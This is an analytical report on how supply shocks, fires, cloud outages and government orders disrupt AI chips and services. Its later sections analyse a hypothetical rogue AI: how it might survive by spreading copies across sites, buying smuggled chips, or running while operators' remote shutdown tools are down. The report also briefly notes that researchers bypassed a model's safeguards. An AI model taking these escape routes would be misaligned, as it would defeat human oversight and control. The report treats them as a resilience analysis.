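Helium has been a harder test because the shortage has lasted much longer. Gas companies collect helium as a by-product when they chill natural gas into a liquid for shipping, and Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and shipping mostly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In March Iran struck Qatar's largest gas plant and damaged helium production lines that could take years to rebuild, according to Small's *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (2026). Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that the world was still missing about 30% of its usual supply in early November.

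East Asian chipmakers looked badly exposed. Fortune (2026) reported that South Korea imported about 65% of its helium from Qatar. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. This dependence had grown even though the neon shortage of 2022 had shown the danger of relying on one supplier. In March, a helium consultant estimated that chipmakers could store only about six weeks' supply, and roughly 200 special containers were stuck near the strait, according to Tom's Hardware.

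Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, found no measurable effect of the helium shortage on the chip industry's sales or production after ten weeks. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the shortage to cost it about half a percentage point of profit margin each quarter. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

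Recycling and new suppliers explain this better than stockpiles do, because a six-week stockpile would not last eight months. TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of its helium on site, so it buys only 10% to 20% of what it uses. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July all three were buying more of these gases from American suppliers than from anyone else. A temporary Chinese export ban had tightened supply further.

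Chipmakers could also outbid other customers. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate that they use 24% of the world's helium. If a third of the supply disappears, the rest is still nearly three times what they need. Japan's largest industrial gas supplier raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026), but chipmakers can easily afford that. They have no good substitute for helium, and the physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much.

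Some other users of helium have to go without. Hospitals need liquid helium for MRI scanners, and laboratories need it to cool superconducting magnets. A hospital might have trouble refilling its scanner while the AI that reads the scans runs normally. The American government sold its federal helium reserve in 2024. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that the government added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026.

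The closure of the strait also threatened the fabs' electricity, since it blocked about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30% to 40% of their power from gas. But electricity cost TSMC only about 3% of its revenue in 2024. Epoch AI calculates that prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production, and by April they had risen far less. Being able to pay more would not help as much if power stations ran out of fuel. Epoch AI expects governments would then ration other businesses' electricity first, which seems likely given how much Taiwan and South Korea earn from chips.

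### If Taiwan stopped producing

If AI companies lost their supply of chips from Taiwan, they could not buy enough elsewhere, because almost nobody else makes the chips they need. Most of the chipmaker TSMC's fabs are on the island, which has frequent earthquakes and which China claims as its territory. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but processors made there still need packaging.

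New AI chips would keep arriving for a few months after TSMC stopped production. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If both steps stopped on the same day, customers would have about two months of deliveries left, plus any warehouse stock. If packaging could continue somewhere else, they would have up to four months.

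After that, the world would have only a small supply of new AI chips. Huawei's chips, which come from a separate supply chain, made up about 6% of the total in 2025. Other companies' advanced fabs would struggle to replace the lost production quickly, because they already have customers and designers usually need more than a year to adapt a chip to another company's manufacturing process. Those fabs make about 10% of advanced processors, which is close to the 12% or so that AI chips needed in 2025. Chip designers would also have to find another source of packaging.

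Estimates of how long a full recovery would take vary widely. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. Pessimists expect closer to 15 years, because the new factories would need machines from an overstretched ASML and engineers with skills that few people outside Taiwan have.

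AI would probably recover sooner than the rest of the electronics industry, because AI companies need a fairly small share of the processors and can pay more than anyone else. ASML and the three HBM makers are also based outside Taiwan, although one of them, Micron, has large memory plants there. It seems possible for the supply of AI chips to recover in three years if nothing else breaks. But a war over Taiwan might well spread to South Korea or Japan, which could cut off the supply of HBM too.

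### How long the existing chips would last

Without new chips, the stock shrinks as chips fail. The best-known data on how quickly this happens come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language model. Meta trained the largest version on 16,384 GPUs and recorded every unexpected interruption for 54 days. There were 419, of which Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults had killed one GPU, the annual failure rate would be:

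δ = 220 ÷ (16,384 × 54/365) = 0.091, or about 9% a year

(The report's table also gives the 148 faults as 30.1% of the total, which would make them 126 and the rate about 8%. The individual counts add up to 419 only with 148.)

Suppose that every working chip has the same chance of failing at any moment, whatever its age. The number that fail each year is then proportional to the number still working, N:

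dN/dt = −δN

The solution is exponential decay from the starting number, N₀:

N(t) = N₀ · e^(−δt)

Half the chips are left when e^(−δt) = ½, which gives:

t = ln 2 ÷ δ = 0.693 ÷ 0.091 ≈ 7.6 years

So a fleet that nobody replenished would halve in between seven and eight years. After 15 years about a quarter would still work.

Newer data from Meta suggest a lower rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. GPU memory caused 22.9% of them and faulty GPU computation 7.4%. With eight GPUs in each server, that comes to:

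2.3 × 0.303 × 365 ÷ 8,000 = 0.032, or about 3% a year

The failure rate in the table depends on which interruptions count as dead GPUs. The highest rate counts every interruption in Llama 3's training as a dead GPU, including those caused by software bugs and broken network cables. That rate is close to the one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours that Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives as an example of how often failures interrupt training.

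| Basis | Failures a year | Time until half are left | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Llama 3 interruption | 17% | 4 years | 42% |
| GPU and memory faults, Llama 3 | 9% | 7.6 years | 64% |
| GPU and memory faults, Meta's newer job | 3% | 22 years | 85% |

The 3% rate may be too low. Meta had become quicker to isolate faulty GPUs, and the interruptions don't include GPUs that engineers remove before they crash a job. Salpekar and colleagues also put some GPU faults in another category. They expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times the rate per server in the smaller job. If GPUs and their memory caused the same share of those failures, their failure rate would be back at about 9%.

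Many faults, however, can be repaired. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Engineers cleared many errors by resetting a GPU or rebooting its server, and replaced a GPU when its memory repeatedly failed to repair itself. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time. Counting every interruption as a permanent chip failure therefore overstates how fast a fleet decays.

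A chip's risk of failure also depends on its age. Defective units in new electronics often fail early, during a burn-in period. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models trained on a brand-new cluster, notes that new clusters are more likely to contain faulty GPUs. If Meta's GPUs were also new, their failure rate could have fallen after the first months. Chips also wear out eventually, but 54 days of data can't show when. The formula leaves out both effects because it gives every chip the same risk at every age.

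Long-running machines suggest that most chips survive for at least six years. The blogger Sean Goedecke points to Summit, an American supercomputer that ran more than 27,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2018 to 2024, and found no sign that its operators had to replace them all. He also quotes an anonymous commenter who said a university cluster lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or less than 4% a year, though this is only an anecdote.

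A half-life of 7 to 20 years seems reasonable if technicians keep repairing the servers, but it could be much shorter without them. If 9% of GPUs fail each year and one dead GPU puts its whole eight-GPU server out of use, about half the servers would stop within a year. Technicians avoid this by moving good GPUs out of broken servers. Software can sometimes work around one bad GPU, but somebody still has to notice the fault. Cui and colleagues describe a memory error that lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring the GPU closely enough to reset it.

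Companies often stop using a chip for their most advanced work long before it breaks, because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it. If the supply of newer chips stopped, companies would have good reason to keep the old ones running.

### Slower growth and rationing

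Suppose the flow of chips stopped completely and the stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year. The table sets today's computing power to 1 and uses the 9% failure rate.

| Years without new chips | Computing power left | Computing power with continued growth | Share of what people expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 6.3 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 15.6 | 5% |

Almost all of the shortfall comes from lost growth. With a failure rate of 3%, the share after three years would be 6% instead of 5%. The comparison exaggerates the loss if a lack of electricity or money would have slowed growth anyway, but the stock would have to stop growing altogether before failures became the main problem.

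A chip shortage would be a weak defence against a rogue AI that already exists. The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on less than a thousandth of that number. Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A rogue AI that lost access to all new chips could therefore still have years to act, provided it kept some existing chips and people or machines maintained them.

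A break in the chip supply chain would do more to hold back an AI whose plans required much more computing power than already existed. It would also slow companies developing more capable systems, which would give people more time to find problems before those systems were built. Relying on that delay alone would be a mistake, since companies can still improve their software on old chips.

Governments could also restrict the supply of chips deliberately, and the small number of suppliers makes this easier. But smugglers have evaded American export controls on AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. An AI with money and human helpers might also be able to buy smuggled chips.

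For people who depend on AI, a break in chip supply would be much milder than a blackout, because no service would have to stop on the first day. But there is little spare computing capacity to meet growing demand. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described available computing as scarce. Stratechery reports that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, had already said the shortage was of chips, not power.

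AI companies would therefore have to ration access, most likely through higher prices, tighter usage limits and worse free services. They could ease the shortage by postponing the training of new models and using the freed chips to serve customers, but each would be reluctant to do so while its competitors kept training.

Without government intervention, the chips would go to the highest bidders, which might be trading firms rather than hospitals. The same happened in the helium shortage and in the memory shortage of 2025, when demand from AI companies raised prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles. Essential services probably need only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity, so governments could protect them by reserving some of it. Governments would have months to arrange this, compared with the minutes a grid operator has in a blackout.

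Higher prices would also give employers a reason to hand some tasks back to people. This would be fairly easy in the first year after AI took over the work, when many of the people who used to do it would still remember how. After ten years of cheap AI, employers might have to train workers from scratch.

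## The Daejeon data-centre fire and the October 2025 cloud outage

Existing data centres keep running when the chip supply is interrupted, but a fire or a software fault can stop one within hours. In the autumn of 2025, a battery fire in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down 709 government computer systems, some for three months. A few weeks later, an empty address record at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, disrupted services around the world for most of a day without damaging any equipment. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in the Gulf.

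### The fire in Daejeon

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs data centres for the South Korean government. In Daejeon it kept the lithium-ion batteries for its uninterruptible power supply in the same rooms as the servers. NIRS recognised the danger after a fire at a private data centre in 2022 and decided to move the batteries to the basement, but they caught fire during the move.

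The South Korean National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026) gives the timeline. At about 8:15 p.m. on 26 September 2025, a battery sparked in a fifth-floor server room. Staff cut the power to that room at 11:02 p.m., and early the next morning they shut down every system in the building. The fire destroyed 384 batteries, and firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put it out, according to The Korea Times (2025).

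The fire destroyed only 96 systems. *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (MLex, 2025) reports that NIRS shut down the others as a precaution. It could not restart them until technicians had repaired the cooling on the lower floors and then the network equipment. According to *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025), the shutdown disrupted the postal service, emergency calls and public warnings.

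### Backups without standby servers

A backup preserves data, but somebody has to find a working computer and load the data onto it before the service can resume. A standby server in another city can take over the service itself. According to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. None had a standby server, and The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that only 28 of the centre's 647 systems did. NIRS staff therefore had to buy new equipment and restore much of the data by hand.

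G-Drive, an online store for officials' working files, held 858 terabytes and had about 125,000 users. An interior ministry official said it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and, unlike the other systems, was not backed up, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. Its size was a weak reason not to back it up, since 43 hard disks of 20 terabytes each would hold all the data, although a proper backup system costs more than its disks.

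The loss was worst at the Ministry of Personnel Management, which reportedly kept all its working files on G-Drive and none on staff computers. Officials believed that final reports had survived because a separate document system also stored them. That system was the only backup for G-Drive, though it was not meant to be one.

### Ninety-five days of repairs

The table combines the committee's dates with the government's running count, as The Asia Business Daily reported it. The government first said the fire had stopped 647 systems, then revised the number to 709 two weeks later.

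| Date | Systems restored | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 110 of 647 | 17% |
| 9 October | 193 of 709 | 27% |
| 17 October | 357 | 50% |
| 21 October | 424 | 60% |
| 31 October | 631 | 89% |
| 10 November | 689 | 97% |
| 14 November | 693 | 98% |
| 30 December | 709 | 100% |

Dust and soot caused much of the early delay. Cleaning companies had to take servers apart, clean them and test them. A second server room on the fifth floor did not get power back until 11 October. The last 16 systems came back online at another government data centre, in Daegu.

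The order of repairs partly reflected how important each system was. By 17 October, 31 of the 40 top-grade systems were working, compared with about two-fifths of the lowest grade, according to The Asia Business Daily. But in September 2026, South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection (BAI), found that NIRS had never set target recovery times and so had begun with the most heavily damaged rooms. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that 12 of the 58 systems that needed the fastest recovery took more than three weeks.

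The auditors also traced the fire to battery work that the contractors had illegally passed down to two companies not registered for electrical work. They dismantled the racks without fully cutting the power and did not insulate the cable ends properly. NIRS had heard that outside workers were coming but did not check who they were. Five months earlier, an official had turned away a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). During the fire, NIRS asked firefighters not to use water. The batteries were also overdue for replacement, and the government had ignored their supplier's advice for more than a year, The Asia Business Daily's *Police Deploy Lithium Battery Investigators* reports.

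The fire started in the servers' backup power equipment during work to make that equipment safer. Backup equipment can add new ways for a system to fail, and it needs competent people to maintain it.

### What a spare costs

In March 2024 one of the agencies that used the centre asked NIRS for a standby for a top-grade system, but NIRS replied that it could not build one until the government had settled its policy. The government has now promised to close the Daejeon centre by 2030 and has sorted its systems by how quickly they must recover. The most important, such as the register of residents, are to run in two places at once and recover within an hour. Important office systems are to have a live copy of their data and recover within five days.

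The government will not run every system in two places because doing so costs about 20 times as much per system as keeping a live copy of the data. For 2026, the committee planned 212 billion won for 13 systems that run in two places, or about 16 billion won each. Live copies of the data for another 121 systems would cost 94 billion won, or less than 0.8 billion won each.

The two programmes together cost 306 billion won. An analysis for the auditors put the total damage from the fire, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million). The protection would pay for itself by preventing one such fire, but the saving is less obvious if such fires are very rare, since the systems also cost money to run.

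Backup systems also need to be tested. The committee cites the state nuclear power company as a model because it tests its backup centre by cutting the power to its own headquarters without warning. Most organisations would find such a test unpleasant, so many have probably never tried one.

### An empty address at AWS

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and one of its most important is in northern Virginia. The fault there began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it spread.

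DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. To reach it, a program first looks up the service's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS constantly changes DynamoDB's DNS records as it adds and removes machines, so it automates the updates. A program called the Planner makes lists of the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, each run in a separate location and write the lists into the directory. If one copy fails, the others keep working.

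That night two Enactors got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then became unusually slow.
2. The Planner kept making newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor, still relying on its old check, overwrote the new plan with its outdated one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the outdated plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

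The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the three Enactors could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand. The collision could not have happened with a single Enactor. Each Enactor was working properly, and the fault came from how they interacted, whereas common-cause failures usually come from an outside shock that hits every copy.

### Twelve more hours

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. The disruption lasted another twelve hours because other systems had broken down in the meantime.

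| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record goes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and start restarting the server-management software |
| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual servers start again, many without a network connection |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic failover that was removing healthy equipment |
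| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual servers connect normally |
| 1:50 p.m. | Engineers have lifted the last limits on new virtual servers |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

AWS rents out virtual servers, each running on part of a physical machine. Its management software keeps a lease on every physical machine and uses the DynamoDB database to renew it every few minutes. The leases ran out while DynamoDB was down. When it came back, the software tried to renew them all at once and could not keep up.

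The software got stuck because requests expired before it could reach them. Suppose it can handle 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. It can then clear a queue of up to 10,000. If 50,000 requests arrive together, most expire before their turn and rejoin the queue, so the software spends its time on expired requests and the queue does not clear however long the engineers wait. AWS had no recovery procedure for this, so its engineers tried several things before they reduced the incoming work and restarted the software on selected machines. Grid operators do much the same in a black start, when they reconnect customers a few at a time.

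New virtual servers then joined the network before their connections were ready. They repeatedly failed and then passed automatic health checks, which kept removing working equipment from service. Turning off this automatic protection restored the lost capacity.

### Why other regions had trouble

AWS builds its regions to be separate, and most of the damage stayed in Virginia. But some services elsewhere relied on Virginia for small tasks. Customers in other regions had trouble signing in to AWS's management website if their sign-in went through Virginia. In every region, some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries because a defect made the software look up each user's groups on a server in Virginia.

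During the October 2025 outage, AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but it still locked out customers because a system that checked their accounts was returning wrong responses. The designers had prepared for that system failing to respond, but not for it returning a wrong response.

The outage affected users worldwide because many companies ran their services in Virginia. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among those affected. AWS then switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct them. Its other regions had been running the same faulty design, and the failure was confined to one region only because of its unusual timing.

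### Drone strikes in the Gulf

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that back one another up. Its region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three zones. In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two AWS facilities there, and another drone damaged a facility in Bahrain by landing nearby. AWS confirmed all three incidents. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from firefighting damaged more equipment. The National (2026) reports that the damage impaired services for businesses, financial institutions and government bodies.

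Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired at the same time. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* reports that the third kept working at first, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls the simultaneous loss unprecedented and says standard recovery plans, which assume a fire or power cut at one site, could not handle it. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and took that whole region offline.

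AWS expected repairs to take several months. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* pointed out that renewed fighting would make repairs risky to start and that chip shortages could slow them. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had survived the first strikes. AWS gave no reopening date and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

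Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS had told them to do so while part of the UAE region was still working. Although the zones failed together, copies in other countries still worked.

### Buildings, data and control

| What was lost | Where | What helped | What failed together | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings or rooms | Daejeon, the UAE, Bahrain | Working sites in other cities or countries | Batteries and servers in one room, nearby zones in a war | Months, or still under way |
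| Data | G-Drive, Bahrain, one UAE zone | Copies stored far away | Every copy in one building or region | None |
| A control system | AWS in Virginia | Virtual servers already running, database copies in other regions | Three Enactors, sign-in services that relied on Virginia | About 15 hours |

Distance is the best protection for buildings and data, if it exceeds the reach of the shock. A basement is far enough from a small fire and another zone is far enough from a large one, but a war may require a site in another country. Distance does not protect against a software fault if every site runs the same software.

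Live copies also protect poorly against mistakes. If software wrongly deletes a file, a copy that updates within seconds deletes it too. An older backup that the software cannot reach would survive, although restoring it takes longer and loses the latest work. An organisation therefore needs a live copy to recover quickly from a fire and a separate backup to recover from software faults.

InfoQ (2025) reports that the AWS outage set off a debate about redundancy, using several regions, and leaving public clouds altogether. Using several regions has the best evidence behind it. Customers who already kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them during the outage, though the copies had trouble staying in sync with the Virginia tables. Leaving public clouds is harder to recommend, because the Daejeon centre was owned by the government that used it and took far longer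 to recover than AWS.

### Two AI services in the same building

A hospital might pay for two AI services so that one can replace the other, but the second gives little protection if both run in the same cloud region. They could well do so, because five companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity and competing AI companies rent from the same ones, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do from AWS. Even services that run on separate chips might share a sign-in system or database, and the AWS outage shows that losing one of these can stop the services that depend on it. The hospital would have to ask both suppliers which regions, cloud companies and sign-in systems they depend on, and the suppliers might not know all the answers.

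AI services may also find it harder to move than AWS's ordinary customers did in the Gulf, because they need scarce chips. Suppose a company runs its AI in *n* equal regions, each using a share *u* of its capacity. If one region fails, the others can take over its work only if:

*u* ≤ (*n* − 1)/*n*

With five regions, each must normally leave a fifth of its chips idle so that the other four can take over if one fails. If all five run at 95% of capacity, the remaining four would need almost 119% of theirs. AI companies that keep their chips busy are therefore less able to cope with the loss of a region.

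People can sometimes replace a lost system with something simpler. The Daejeon fire shut down South Korea's national system for reporting infectious diseases for a month. Officials took urgent reports on an existing telephone hotline, and within a day local health centres were entering other cases into ordinary online forms. The forms captured 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the official records once the system was restored. This worked well, but it depended on commercial internet services that the fire had not affected and on staff who knew which details mattered.

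AWS's engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery. An AI assistant running in the affected region might have failed along with those tools.

### What a rogue AI would lose with one site

An AI model is a set of files that is small by data-centre standards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so G-Drive could have held more than 400 copies. A rogue AI with copies at several distant sites would therefore lose none of its abilities if one site burned down.

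An AI that lost a data centre to fire would lose the chips there, any work in progress and any notes or plans stored nowhere else. It might also lose contact with machines or people it reached through that site. Even the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, accounts for less than a tenth of the capacity on Epoch AI's incomplete list, so one fire would do little damage to an AI spread across many sites. The damage would be greater for an AI that needed a very large cluster to keep improving itself, because few other sites could replace the one it lost.

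Saved files are also useless without computers to run them. South Korea had backups of 95 destroyed systems and still needed weeks to get many of them working. A rogue AI that lost its chips would have to buy or steal others, or divert chips from its other tasks. It would also need people to rebuild the site. AWS is struggling to restore its Gulf regions even though it has money, staff and the support of local authorities, and an AI in open conflict with people would have far less help.

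A control-system failure would affect a rogue AI differently. Virtual servers already running in Virginia kept working throughout the AWS outage, so an AI on them could have carried on, but it would have struggled to start new copies for about half a day. Operators might also have been unable to stop the AI with their normal remote tools for several hours. By AWS's account, a machine that had lost its lease needed a new one before its virtual servers could change state, and shutting down is such a change. Operators could still have cut the power at the building.

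Spreading out also creates problems for the AI. Its copies would have to agree on a plan while some of them were slow, cut off or out of date, and the Enactors failed at a much simpler job with only three copies. Without coordination, the copies might work against one another, but if they coordinated through one database or cloud account, people could try to take that away. Copies of one model are also likely to share its weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool the others.

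## When AI services are withdrawn

An AI service can stop even when every server, cable and power line is working. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. This loss lasted nearly three weeks, compared with about 15 hours for the AWS outage of October 2025, but Anthropic's customers could still use its slightly weaker models.

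### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released the two models, which share the same underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards that block many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and agencies look for flaws in their own software.

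According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some of its competitors', could find the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the evening of the order, says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Peter Swire, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that the government's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans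 included."

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Off | Government approves access for some US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Other partners, including foreign ones, still waiting |

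Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer. The model was also slightly less useful for programmers when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

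### What users switched to

Opus 4.8 was also the easiest substitute during the withdrawal. Cosmic, whose customers use AI agents to manage website content, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that it automatically moved every agent and workflow from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 returned, Cosmic kept customers on Opus 4.8 unless they chose to switch back. This is a vendor's account of its own work, and it gives no figures on how much worse the results were.

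Moving to another company's models takes longer. The US Department of War fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-June, about three months later, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows elsewhere and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider." Up to a third of the work still remained, despite the department's strong motives and huge budget. Military systems need more checks than a website does, and an organisation that had prepared a second supplier in advance would move much faster.

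Some users may have turned to models they could download and run themselves. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published another a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say the timing was no coincidence. That is plausible for the announcements, but training such a model takes much longer than a day or two. They also report that Chinese downloadable models now account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, up from less than 2% in late 2024. But that rise took place over a year and a half, so it is weak evidence of what happened during two weeks in June. Nobody seems to have counted how many users left Anthropic because of the order.

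Security teams had the clearest complaint. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government in an open letter to reverse its decision. Mozilla's experience shows why they wanted the models. Its engineers used Mythos Preview, an earlier version, to find 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in a single Firefox release. However, Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so Glasswing partners could presumably still use Mythos Preview. They lost the ability to find vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 could catch but Mythos Preview would miss, and no one has published an estimate of that loss.

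Foreign security teams waited longest to regain access to Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the organisations that regained it on 26 June were all American. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that the order had also cut off allied governments.

### The missing evidence on cost

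Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much money, time or work users lost because of the withdrawal. Three figures could be mistaken for such a measurement.

Gizmodo reports that, in the fintech company Ramp's data on 70,000 businesses, Fable 5 brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers in August, far less than Opus 4.8. Some businesses may have stayed away because they feared another withdrawal, but Fable 5 is also more expensive, and Gizmodo gives the price as the main reason. The research company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, though this is a forecast about investors and regulators. *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings, notes that Anthropic's published revenue figures are too far apart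 in time to isolate a 19-day gap, and argues that people cannot become dependent on a product in three days.

The newsletter is a weak source, but the last point is convincing. In June 2026, people lost a tool they had barely started to use, which is little evidence of what would happen if they lost one they had built their work around for years.

A better-measured case is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted four weeks in April 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the activity of programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), followed more than 8,000 people and found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many Italians had found ways round the ban. A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity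 Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered over 36,000 people and no longer found the large drop. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT.

The later result is more reliable because its sample is larger. It suggests that losing an AI service in 2023 was a minor nuisance for most programmers. Coding agents now do far more of the programming, so the same ban would probably be more disruptive today.

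### Outages at OpenAI and Cloudflare

Ordinary faults also interrupt AI services, usually for hours. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating system update on OpenAI's GPU servers cut many of them off from the network. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on were unreliable for more than ten hours. OpenAI reported that, at the worst point, about 35% of requests to ChatGPT and 25% of requests from other companies' software failed. Most requests still worked, so a user could try again, but software that needed dozens of successful requests in a row was much more likely to be interrupted. If each request fails independently a quarter of the time, a task that needs ten requests finishes without an error only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

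On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude became unavailable to many users at the same time. Their owners compete and run separate models, but both used Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up internet traffic. A change to one of Cloudflare's databases doubled the size of a file that its software used to recognise bots. The software crashed on machines around the world because the file exceeded a built-in limit. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and service was back to normal after about six. During the outage, a firm that paid for ChatGPT and kept Claude as its backup could have lost both.

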